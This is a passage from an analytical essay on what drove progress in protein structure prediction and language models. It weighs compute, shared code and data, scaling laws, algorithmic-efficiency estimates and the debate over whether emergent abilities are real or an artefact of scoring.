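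Jumper and colleagues tested versions of the model with parts removed and found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. This makes it unlikely that a single missing technique had held the field back. The paper has 34 authors, nearly all of them at DeepMind, and few university groups could put that many people on one program for two years.

### Whether computing power was overwhelming

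Donoho writes that DeepMind "deployed overwhelming computational resources", won, and publicized its win, while the CASP community had been gradually improving predictions for decades without a publicity budget. On this reading, DeepMind used its wealth to finish work that others had mostly done.

The published figures for training compute do not fit this well. One training run used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Google rates a two-core chip at 123 trillion operations per second, so the run used at most about 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI used about 40 times as much to train its language model GPT-3 in the same year. DeepMind trained several networks, and the trial runs behind the design may have used far more compute than the final ones. Most university laboratories could not have afforded all those trials. But a well-funded one could have afforded the final run, and a group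 led from Columbia University later trained its own copy, OpenFold, to about the same accuracy.

Lupas and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They argue that decades of work by highly trained scientists and billions of dollars of public money produced the data, but the breakthrough needed networks that could find patterns people could not. They wonder whether the problem had been too hard for the human mind. This explains why progress had been so slow, but they give too little credit to the statisticians who had raised the precision of contact predictions from 27 to 47 per cent.

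The contest may also have directed some of the field's effort to an unproductive task. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough models, because they assumed that only simulated physics could position the atoms exactly. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, conclude that the 2020 results suggest this assumption was wrong. No refined model came close to what AlphaFold 2 produced directly.

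In 2022, CASP added RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds. The rules were the same, and many of the same researchers took part, now with access to AlphaFold 2's code. Two years later, deep learning was still no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and almost all predictions were poor when there was no template. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. RNA may also be harder to predict for other reasons. Even so, the result suggests that a public contest, shared code and modern computers achieve little without enough data.

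This supports the data part of the scale explanation, but most of the protein data was available because experimenters had to share it. The emergence explanation gets little support from either molecule. AlphaFold 2 had a different design from its predecessor and was not a larger copy that crossed a threshold, and the two-year gap between CASP rounds makes any progress look more abrupt than it was.

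### After the release of AlphaFold 2

By 2020, rival groups had caught up with DeepMind's 2018 result, and even the automatic servers were about as accurate as the best 2018 entries. This fits Donoho's expectation that a community will quickly overtake any one laboratory's achievement. But the other groups did not take the lead, because DeepMind had improved even more and was further ahead than in 2018.

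DeepMind explained AlphaFold 2 at the CASP conference in late 2020 and published the paper and code in July 2021. In the meantime, David Baker's group at the University of Washington used the public description to build RoseTTAFold, which was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier academic programs. As with hidden Markov models in speech recognition, a good description was enough for a capable team to reproduce most of the improvement in a few months.

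The code let many more people use the method. DeepMind and a European institute also published nearly 250,000 predicted structures, and volunteers built ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold 2 from a web browser. *Where to From Here?* describes how researchers combined AlphaFold with RoseTTAFold to examine 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins and found 106 previously unknown assemblies. The release did not include the training code, so AlphaFold 2 did not meet Donoho's standard until OpenFold's developers wrote their own.

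DeepMind did not enter the next round of CASP, in 2022, which tested whether others could improve on what it had released. The main score for complexes, in which several proteins fit together, almost doubled, partly because DeepMind had published a version of AlphaFold for complexes in 2021. But Björn Wallner's group in Sweden got better results on the difficult complexes of antibodies with their targets by running the program many times with random variations and choosing among the predictions.

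In 2024 another group gave all the entrants about 8,040 such models for each of many proteins. The less successful groups improved, but the best results generally did not. In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, open disclosure similarly raised the average and reduced variety.

For single proteins, CASP scores rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, probably because most predictions were already about as accurate as the experiments. AlphaFold's release in 2021 had given everyone the same strong starting point. Most of the 2024 entries used some version of AlphaFold, and the best were only slightly better than AlphaFold alone.

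### AlphaFold 3 and its rebuilds

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024. The model predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The paper described the method in detail but did not include the code. Outsiders could use a web server with a daily limit and restrictions on commercial work. Many scientists objected, and in November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and offered the trained parameters to academics on request.

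By then other groups had already built their own versions of AlphaFold 3. The Chinese company Baidu published HelixFold3 in August, almost four months after the paper, and described its accuracy as comparable. In September the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1. Chai reported that, on a public test of small molecules bound to proteins, its model placed 77 per cent of the molecules within 2 Å of the right position, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. In November a group at MIT released Boltz-1, which it reported was also about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. The group also released the training code and allowed anyone to use the model for any purpose.

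These are the developers' own figures on data that was already public, so they are weaker evidence than a blind test. Chai-1 and Boltz-1 came out after the 2024 predictions were due, so the 2026 round of CASP is the first that can test them under its rules. The most important test is on small molecules, where the organisers ran AlphaFold 3 as a control in 2024 and it comfortably beat every entrant, with a median error just over 1 Å. AlphaFold 3 improved only modestly on AlphaFold 2 for single proteins and complexes, so rivals had much less to copy there. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also cite a separate study in which this type of method was dramatically less accurate on complexes unlike the known ones.

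Withholding the code therefore delayed other groups by roughly four to six months. Several of them spent that time and computing on rebuilding the same program, whereas they could start improving AlphaFold 2 as soon as its code was released in July 2021. The delay would probably have been longer if DeepMind had kept everything secret, because the groups had a detailed paper, a server whose output they could compare with their own, the Protein Data Bank, and public code for AlphaFold 2 to adapt. Their success shows that a laboratory can't protect a lead for long by withholding code alone, but it doesn't show what would happen if the laboratory also withheld the description of its method.

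The open programs have since taken on new tasks. In June 2025 the MIT group released Boltz-2, which also predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein, a task on which CASP's entrants had done badly the year before. Its developers say it approaches the accuracy of slow physical simulations. *Using generative AI to transform peptide hits into small molecule leads*, published in April 2026, describes a wide choice of prediction models but still considers experimental structures the best starting point for designing drugs.

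Data may now be harder to share than code. Drug companies hold many unpublished structures of proteins bound to small molecules. Some of these companies are helping to train OpenFold3, another open reproduction of AlphaFold 3, on their structures, which will stay private. Outsiders could then run the resulting model and read its code, but not retrain it from scratch.

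## Language-model training: how much came from compute and how much from ideas

Language models took far more compute to train than AlphaFold 2, so they better support the view that progress comes from scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind notable AI models has grown about fourfold every year. If shared ideas matter a great deal even for language models, the open-research explanation holds up in the case where it is most likely to fail.

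### The argument for scale

Rich Sutton bases *The Bitter Lesson* on about seventy years of AI research, including work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers' insights helped for a while, but then progress stalled and a more general method did better. He names search and learning as the two general methods that keep improving as computers get faster. The lesson is bitter because the success of the general method makes the researchers' hard-won insights look unimportant.

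Sutton explains the pattern by the falling price of computation. A researcher with a fixed computer does best by adding knowledge, but over a period slightly longer than a typical project, computers become much faster and that advantage disappears. Search and learning are also ideas, so the essay is advice about which ideas to look for, although both its admirers and its critics often treat it as a claim that ideas don't matter.

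Sutton argued from history. The scaling laws gave his view numbers. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early version for language models in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a revised one in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained. Both groups trained many models of different sizes and fitted a curve to the results. The Chinchilla formula is:

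L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss on new text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

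Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The table applies this formula to three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Probability of correct token |
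|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 3.2 billion | 63 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.32 | 9.9% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.13 | 11.8% |

Even a perfect model would reach only about 18 per cent, because the loss E would remain. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the loss above E, so halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute.

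The strongest part of the scale explanation is that these returns, though they may look poor, are predictable. A laboratory can fit the curve to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before paying for it. A company with enough money could therefore train a better model without waiting for a new idea.

### Donoho's objection

Donoho says the same curves show "a breathtakingly bad exchange rate". He says a power law with an exponent so close to zero is as bad as anything he has seen documented in empirical science. He argues that nobody will be able to afford much more scaling, because data centres already use a noticeable share of the world's energy and ageing populations will want to spend their savings on medicine and nursing. He also thinks Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of transistors on a chip, stopped working ten years before he wrote.

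Donoho answers Sutton with the example of the fast Fourier transform, a method from the 1960s that splits a signal into its frequencies. The obvious method takes about n² operations for a list of n numbers, whereas the fast one takes about n × log n. For a million numbers, that is roughly 50,000 times less work. Donoho argues that such ideas made digital communications and smartphones possible, and that without products people wanted to buy, nobody would have paid for forty years of faster chips. This is a good argument that growth in computing depended on ideas. But those ideas were mostly about signals and networks, so the argument doesn't show how much of the progress in language models came from ideas about language models.

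Donoho also predicted in October 2023 that training costs could not rise by another factor of a hundred or a thousand. It is too early to judge this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. At that rate, if compute grows fourfold a year, costs roughly triple annually and would pass a hundred times their 2023 level in late 2027. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

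Performance has risen faster since Donoho wrote. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. The best models gained about 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and about 0.69 units a year after that. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about one unit higher than GPT-4. Among Meta's Llama models, which come in several sizes trained in the same way, ten times as much compute adds roughly 0.4 units. The diminishing returns to compute therefore look much less severe when one measures tasks instead of loss, though each further gain of 0.4 units still takes ten times as much compute.

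The speed-up isn't clear evidence for scale either. Ho and colleagues think a large part of it probably came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. This method counts as an idea, although using it takes a lot of compute.

### Counting ideas in units of compute

Researchers compare ideas with compute by measuring how much compute a new method saves. The method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same performance. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is three. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI used this approach on image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

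The best-known figure for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and estimated that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8 times a year. Training compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Because these factors multiply, their shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where compute contributed a little over three fifths of the combined growth and methods the rest.

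However, nobody had observed those methods at work. The estimate attributes any improvement that compute does not explain to "algorithms", much as economists attribute growth that labour and capital do not explain to technical progress. It does not identify the ideas responsible, which Gundlach and colleagues set out to list.

They began with ablations, experiments in which a researcher puts one older component back into a modern system and measures how much more compute the system needs. They did this on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

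| Newer component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each step instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to move each parameter during training | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Tells the network where each token is in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | Transforms the numbers between layers | 1.17 |
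| Newer learning-rate schedules | Reduce the size of the changes as training goes on | Under 1.05 |

These gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with the older kind of network that it replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gave an improvement of 21.7 times, but they measured only 7.9. Removing one component alone overstates its value if it was chosen to work with the others. Adding generous estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenisers and another type of design brings the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

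### Two changes whose value grew with scale

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for methods whose gain depends on how much compute one has. They found two.

The larger improvement was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, so it can lose an early detail that matters later. In a transformer, attention lets each token draw directly on all the tokens before it. A transformer can also process every position in a training text at once, which suits GPUs well.

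The team trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of up to 29 million on the same web text. For each type of network, they fitted a curve in which the loss above a floor of 1.9 falls as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a transformer without the improvements made since 2017. The table gives the loss at two compute budgets, calculated from their curves.

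| Network | Loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Loss at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.37 | 3.23 |
| Early transformer | 3.77 | 2.73 |

The loss falls by 1.64 between an LSTM at the small compute budget and a transformer at the large one. The extra compute accounts for 1.04 to 1.14 of this and the transformer for 0.50 to 0.60, depending on which change comes first. If the curves are right, about two thirds of the improvement came from compute and one third from a single idea, the transformer.

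The transformer's lead in loss shrinks slightly at the larger budget, but its lead in compute grows. An LSTM would need about 60 times as much compute to catch up at the small budget and about 1,300 times as much at the large one. Part of the reason is Donoho's bad exchange rate. Each further cut in loss takes more compute, so an idea that delivers the same cut saves more compute. The transformer also makes better use of scale. If its compute advantage had stayed at 60 times, the gap in loss at the larger budget would have been only 0.32.

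The other change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget in 2023, that advice gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. For the same budget, their formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. It needs 3.7 times less compute to match the loss that the earlier advice achieves with the full budget.

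Gundlach and colleagues put the pieces together for the 2023 budget. Replacing LSTMs with early transformers, sized as Kaplan advised, gives a factor of 352. Rebalancing gives 3.7, and everything else gives 2.6. The total is about 3,360. The share of the two scale-dependent changes is:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) = 7.17 / 8.12 = 0.88

The two changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone for 72 per cent. The remaining factor of 2.6 is the product of about 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and about 1.3 from four changes to the transformer that are now standard.

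### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest model in these experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by a factor of more than 60,000. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimates. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the loss fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total, so the conclusion about their share is more reliable than the figure of 3,360.

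The history of the second change gives reason for caution about this method. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistaken advice partly to his team's extrapolating from models that were too small, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate in much the same way.

The LSTM may also be a weak baseline, like the untuned methods that made new recommender systems look good. Gundlach and colleagues took its settings from a respected 2017 study, tuned the learning rate in the same way for each type of network, and checked that a second layer did not help. But thousands of people have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs. They admit that more tuning might narrow the gap. Their code is public, and the final experiments took only three days on eight older GPUs, so sceptics can look for better settings themselves.

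Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on which older algorithm is used as the reference, even if every measurement is correct. Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time but no new ideas. Its methods seem to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. A statement that "algorithms improve threefold a year" therefore means little unless it specifies the older algorithm and the compute budget.

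The reconstruction falls short of the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. The 2024 estimate may be too high. Parker Whitfill has argued that its method confuses growth in compute with better algorithms, and that correcting this could lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. The reconstruction may also be too low, because the experiments leave out something that several people now think mattered more than any change to the network.

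### Better data

Every network in the study trained on the same web text, so the experiments could not measure the effect of better training data. Loss is also a poor measure of that effect, because it depends on the text used for scoring. A model trained on carefully chosen text may answer questions far better without being much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers in 2022 to 2024 mainly scaled up models and data and changed the network very little. He thinks changes to the network have since begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining model recipes and text collections from different years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, a fully open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText (2019), about nine billion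 tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb (2025), which is far larger and uses a trained classifier to choose useful pages. The newer data helped more than the newer recipes, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that data engineering produced most of the progress of those years.

Gundlach and colleagues cite evidence for a smaller effect. In one large comparison, most older web collections differed in efficiency by at most a factor of three, although the team that ran the comparison claimed a factor of ten for its own new collection. The disagreement probably depends on the tasks tested and the collections compared.

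Shared data fits both the scale explanation and the open-research explanation, as it does in speech recognition and protein structure prediction. In language-model training, choosing the data well also counts as an idea. The leading companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they made the same improvements earlier or found better ones.

### What this means for shared tweaks

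If Gundlach and colleagues are right, four of the most successful tweaks to the transformer together saved only about a quarter of the compute. This result is the most direct evidence so far against Donoho's view that many small, shared improvements add up to rapid progress.

It is not decisive, because not every tweak was meant to save FLOP. Some made large training runs less likely to fail. FlashAttention, which academic researchers published with code, reorganises the calculation so that a GPU spends less time moving data. This saves time and memory without reducing the arithmetic. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made models much more useful without making their initial training cheaper. Small-scale progress may also be faster than the ablations suggest, since Cunningham and colleagues say the training needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between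 2019 and 2026.

A bigger problem for open research is that the largest gains went to whoever had the most compute. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies at the frontier improved their efficiency by thousands of times, while researchers with small budgets had gains closer to those from better hardware. Small experiments may also miss the best ideas. A method that helps only at large scale could lose on a leaderboard for small models, and researchers would then drop it.

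This doesn't mean that the gains from ideas were really gains from compute. The benefit of the fast Fourier transform, Donoho's own example, also grows with scale. It cuts the computation by a factor of about 100 for a list of a thousand numbers and about 50,000 for a list of a million, yet nobody would attribute the saving to the larger lists. The transformer and the compute each made the other more valuable, just as AlexNet needed both its GPUs and its training data. The table of losses roughly divides the fall in loss between them, but there is no single correct way to divide the compute-equivalent gain.

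Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what is at stake. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by training compute, T, so better algorithms always help. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If T then rises to 100, capability jumps to 10,000, because the unused algorithms now have enough compute. In this model, a research community with brilliant ideas but a fixed amount of compute would soon stop making progress, as the scale explanation predicts. The open-research explanation predicts that progress would continue.

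They then give a reason for doubting that we live in that world. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because everyone was scaling up. Someone short of compute has no reason to look for a method that needs a thousand times more than they have, and couldn't test it. If compute stopped growing, researchers would probably look for better ways to use small training runs, as some academic laboratories already do. We can't infer from the record since 2012 how much they would find, because compute grew throughout that period.

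Cunningham and colleagues say that Gundlach's team has shown "conclusively" that the usual model is wrong. The direction of the result is plausible, but "conclusively" is too strong for an extrapolation from models with 29 million parameters.

Other estimates of progress in methods are higher. Ho and colleagues used the Llama models to calculate how much extra compute improves capability when methods stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. They found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Their estimates ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold, mainly because they depend on which Llama family is used. They also assume that gains don't depend on scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute, and they count better data and later training as well as changes to the network. Epoch AI's *The least understood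 driver of AI progress* warns that changing the assumptions could change some such estimates by nearly a factor of ten. These figures are consistent with ideas having played a large role, but they are too uncertain to show that they did.

### Where the transformer came from

The origin of the transformer is the best evidence for the open-research explanation. Attention came from a 2014 paper on machine translation by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who added it to a network that still read text in sequence. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, removed the sequential part, published the result as *Attention Is All You Need* and released the code. They tested their model on public data from WMT, a yearly translation contest, and beat the previous best English-to-German score by more than two points on the standard BLEU scale.

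All of Donoho's practices were therefore in place. The experiments also needed little compute. Barnett estimates that those in the paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, less than a hundredth of one AlphaFold 2 training run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already about 77 times more efficient than an LSTM at the amounts of compute used in 2017, so researchers could see its advantage without training a very large model.

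Within a few years the transformer had largely replaced LSTMs in language processing. OpenAI, which had no part in inventing it, built the first GPT on it in 2018. Later that year Google released BERT, a transformer trained to analyse text, with its code and parameters. The contest made the improvement obvious, and publication let Google's competitors use it, which is how Donoho says progress should work.

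Transformers, like the networks that followed AlexNet, kept improving as companies spent more on them, which is why they became the basis of modern language models. Publication cannot explain the size of those gains. Chinchilla also depended on both spending and publication. DeepMind never released the model, but competitors needed only the published formula, which DeepMind had found through a large set of training runs that few others could afford.

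### Who can afford to find new methods

To find out whether the transformer's small budget was typical, Barnett listed 36 methods that developers used in the initial training of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much compute went into the experiments in the paper that introduced each method.

About half of the 36 methods needed no more compute than OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, Nvidia chips that a well-funded university group can afford. Nine used almost no compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many GPUs, needed almost no total compute but about 20 times the hardware capacity that FlashAttention did.

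On these figures, a broad community could have contributed much of what the leading models use. However, Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported. He leaves out failed attempts, the earlier work that each paper built on, later tests at larger scale, and methods that companies kept secret, which may have taken more compute to develop. He also counts every method equally, although Gundlach's results suggest that most contributed little and that one, which took little compute to develop, contributed a great deal.

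Barnett thinks that government limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think a halt in the growth of compute might slow it substantially. Both could be right, since Barnett is estimating the compute needed to discover a method and Gundlach's team is estimating the compute needed to get its full benefit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that limiting research on algorithms would probably do little unless someone also limited compute. Known methods would presumably keep gaining value as compute budgets grew, even if researchers stopped sharing new ones.

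Developing new methods is also becoming more expensive. Among methods that needed a measurable amount of compute to develop, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computation fell. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to develop. That would be 25,000 times the compute used for the experiments in the transformer paper.

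## Sudden jumps in ability in large language models

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, but people use language models for tasks such as adding numbers, translating sentences and answering exam questions. Scores on these tasks don't always improve as smoothly as loss does.

### The claim of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Most researchers have used this definition since. On a graph of score against training compute, the line is flat before it climbs, and there is no sign of the climb in the flat part.

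"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes an example based on arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. The smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost none of them right, even though some were trained with far more compute than others. The score jumped in the version with 13 billion parameters, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOP.

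Another example is MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions on 57 subjects, including law, history and mathematics. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less averaged about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

A third example shows how experts can be misled when performance stays flat as models grow. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the network's design or its training task might be the cause, and recommended trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute.

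The claim depended on shared tests, because seeing a jump requires scores on the same task, marked in the same way, from models of many sizes. Four of the eight main examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. The BIG-bench team also defined a measure of how abruptly scores rise, which it called "breakthroughness". Much of the evidence for a rival explanation therefore came from public tasks and agreed scores, two of the ingredients in Donoho's account.

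### How a score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, and mistakes on different tokens are independent, then:

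Accuracy ≈ pᴸ

The table shows what happens when an answer has ten tokens.

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The first model gets half of the tokens right, but on a test of 100 questions it has a 91 per cent chance of scoring zero. A researcher who sees that zero may conclude the model can't do the task at all. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes and suddenly seems to have the ability. The probability of the correct token, p, equals e to the power of minus the loss on that token, so a loss that falls smoothly as models grow can produce this pattern without any abrupt change in the model.

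Schaeffer and his co-authors admit that mistakes are not really independent. Forgetting to carry a digit, for example, may make several later digits wrong. They use the formula as an approximation and check whether real models behave roughly as it predicts.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, on two arithmetic tasks. Under an all-or-nothing score, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. The paper then rescored the same answers by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct them, much as NIST had done for speech recognition, and the jump disappeared. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. With only four models, however, "smooth" improvement means little more than that each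 model did better than the next smaller one.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models. At most five of the 39 scoring methods preferred for its tasks showed possible jumps. In a list of claimed jumps that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 per cent appeared under two methods: exact string match, which accepts only a perfect answer, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a mark only if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option. This is strong evidence that scoring matters, though we would also need to know how many of the tasks without jumps used the same two methods.

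BIG-bench is also so large that some apparent jumps could be due to luck, which is another case of the benchmark lottery. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about ten families of models. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, though the paper says about a million.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports jumps created on purpose in networks that process images. Larger networks were steadily better at recognising handwritten characters. But when a network was scored as correct only if it recognised every character in a group, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the networks grew.

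These experiments show that the scoring method can create a jump, but not that it causes every jump. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the best scoring method depends on what people want. Someone who asks for a sum usually needs every digit to be correct, so all-or-nothing scoring is right for that person, and the model does go from useless to useful over a fairly narrow range of sizes.

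### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss was already falling in models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur on tasks where the answer is a single choice. A small change in probability can turn one wrong choice into a right one, but the average over a test's many questions should rise gradually unless a large share of the answers become correct at about the same model size.

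In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, using the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text for all of them. They tested the models on 12 sets of questions and plotted the scores against training loss instead of model size.

A small model trained for longer and a large model trained for less time got about the same score if they had the same loss. On eight of the test sets, including reading comprehension and trivia, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

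The four thresholds were in nearly the same place even though the tasks differed in language and answer format. On the two exam collections, the threshold remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

They also tried the Brier score, which Schaeffer's team had used to remove jumps from LaMDA's results. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on one of four options at random averages 1.5. If it learns to give each option 25 per cent, its score falls to 0.75, although it is still no better than chance at identifying the correct option.

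Du and colleagues found that the Brier score improved before the threshold but was still no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving every option equal probability. A smoothly improving Brier score can therefore mean that a model is becoming less confident in wrong answers, not that it is gaining the ability being tested. This weakens the LaMDA evidence but not the arithmetic results, which used a different score.

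Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the graph shows a bend rather than the sudden jump that people often describe. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to this mixture of text and way of splitting it into tokens. A laboratory with different data would have to find its own threshold, presumably by training models past it.

Some tasks may have a hard limit. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. Changing how answers are scored could not remove that limit. The paper calls this a very strong counterargument to the mirage claim, and it is one for this problem, but the jumps on exam questions may have a different cause.

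### Abrupt changes during training

A jump can also occur while a single model is training. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare one character at a time. They tracked word length, the number of real and invented words, and the range of vocabulary in its output. Early in training, these measures changed together as the output turned from fragments into words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

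If a model this small changes abruptly, abrupt change doesn't require large size. But the result comes from one small model and one small collection of text. Schaeffer's objection also applies to counting correct words, since a word is correct only if every letter is right. Hong and Hong used other statistics partly to answer that objection, but most of these also depend on whole words.

Better evidence comes from repeating the same training with different random starting values. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with models that learn addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in the training data. The runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the general method and one that had not. To rule out an effect of strict scoring, the researchers also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, a continuous measure, and the runs still formed two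 groups.

Differences between training runs could explain why an ability that improves smoothly on average can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose that 20 per cent of training runs succeed at one model size, 50 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the one after. The average rises steadily, but a company that can afford only one run at each size will see either a success or a failure each time, and the size at which the ability seems to appear will depend partly on luck.

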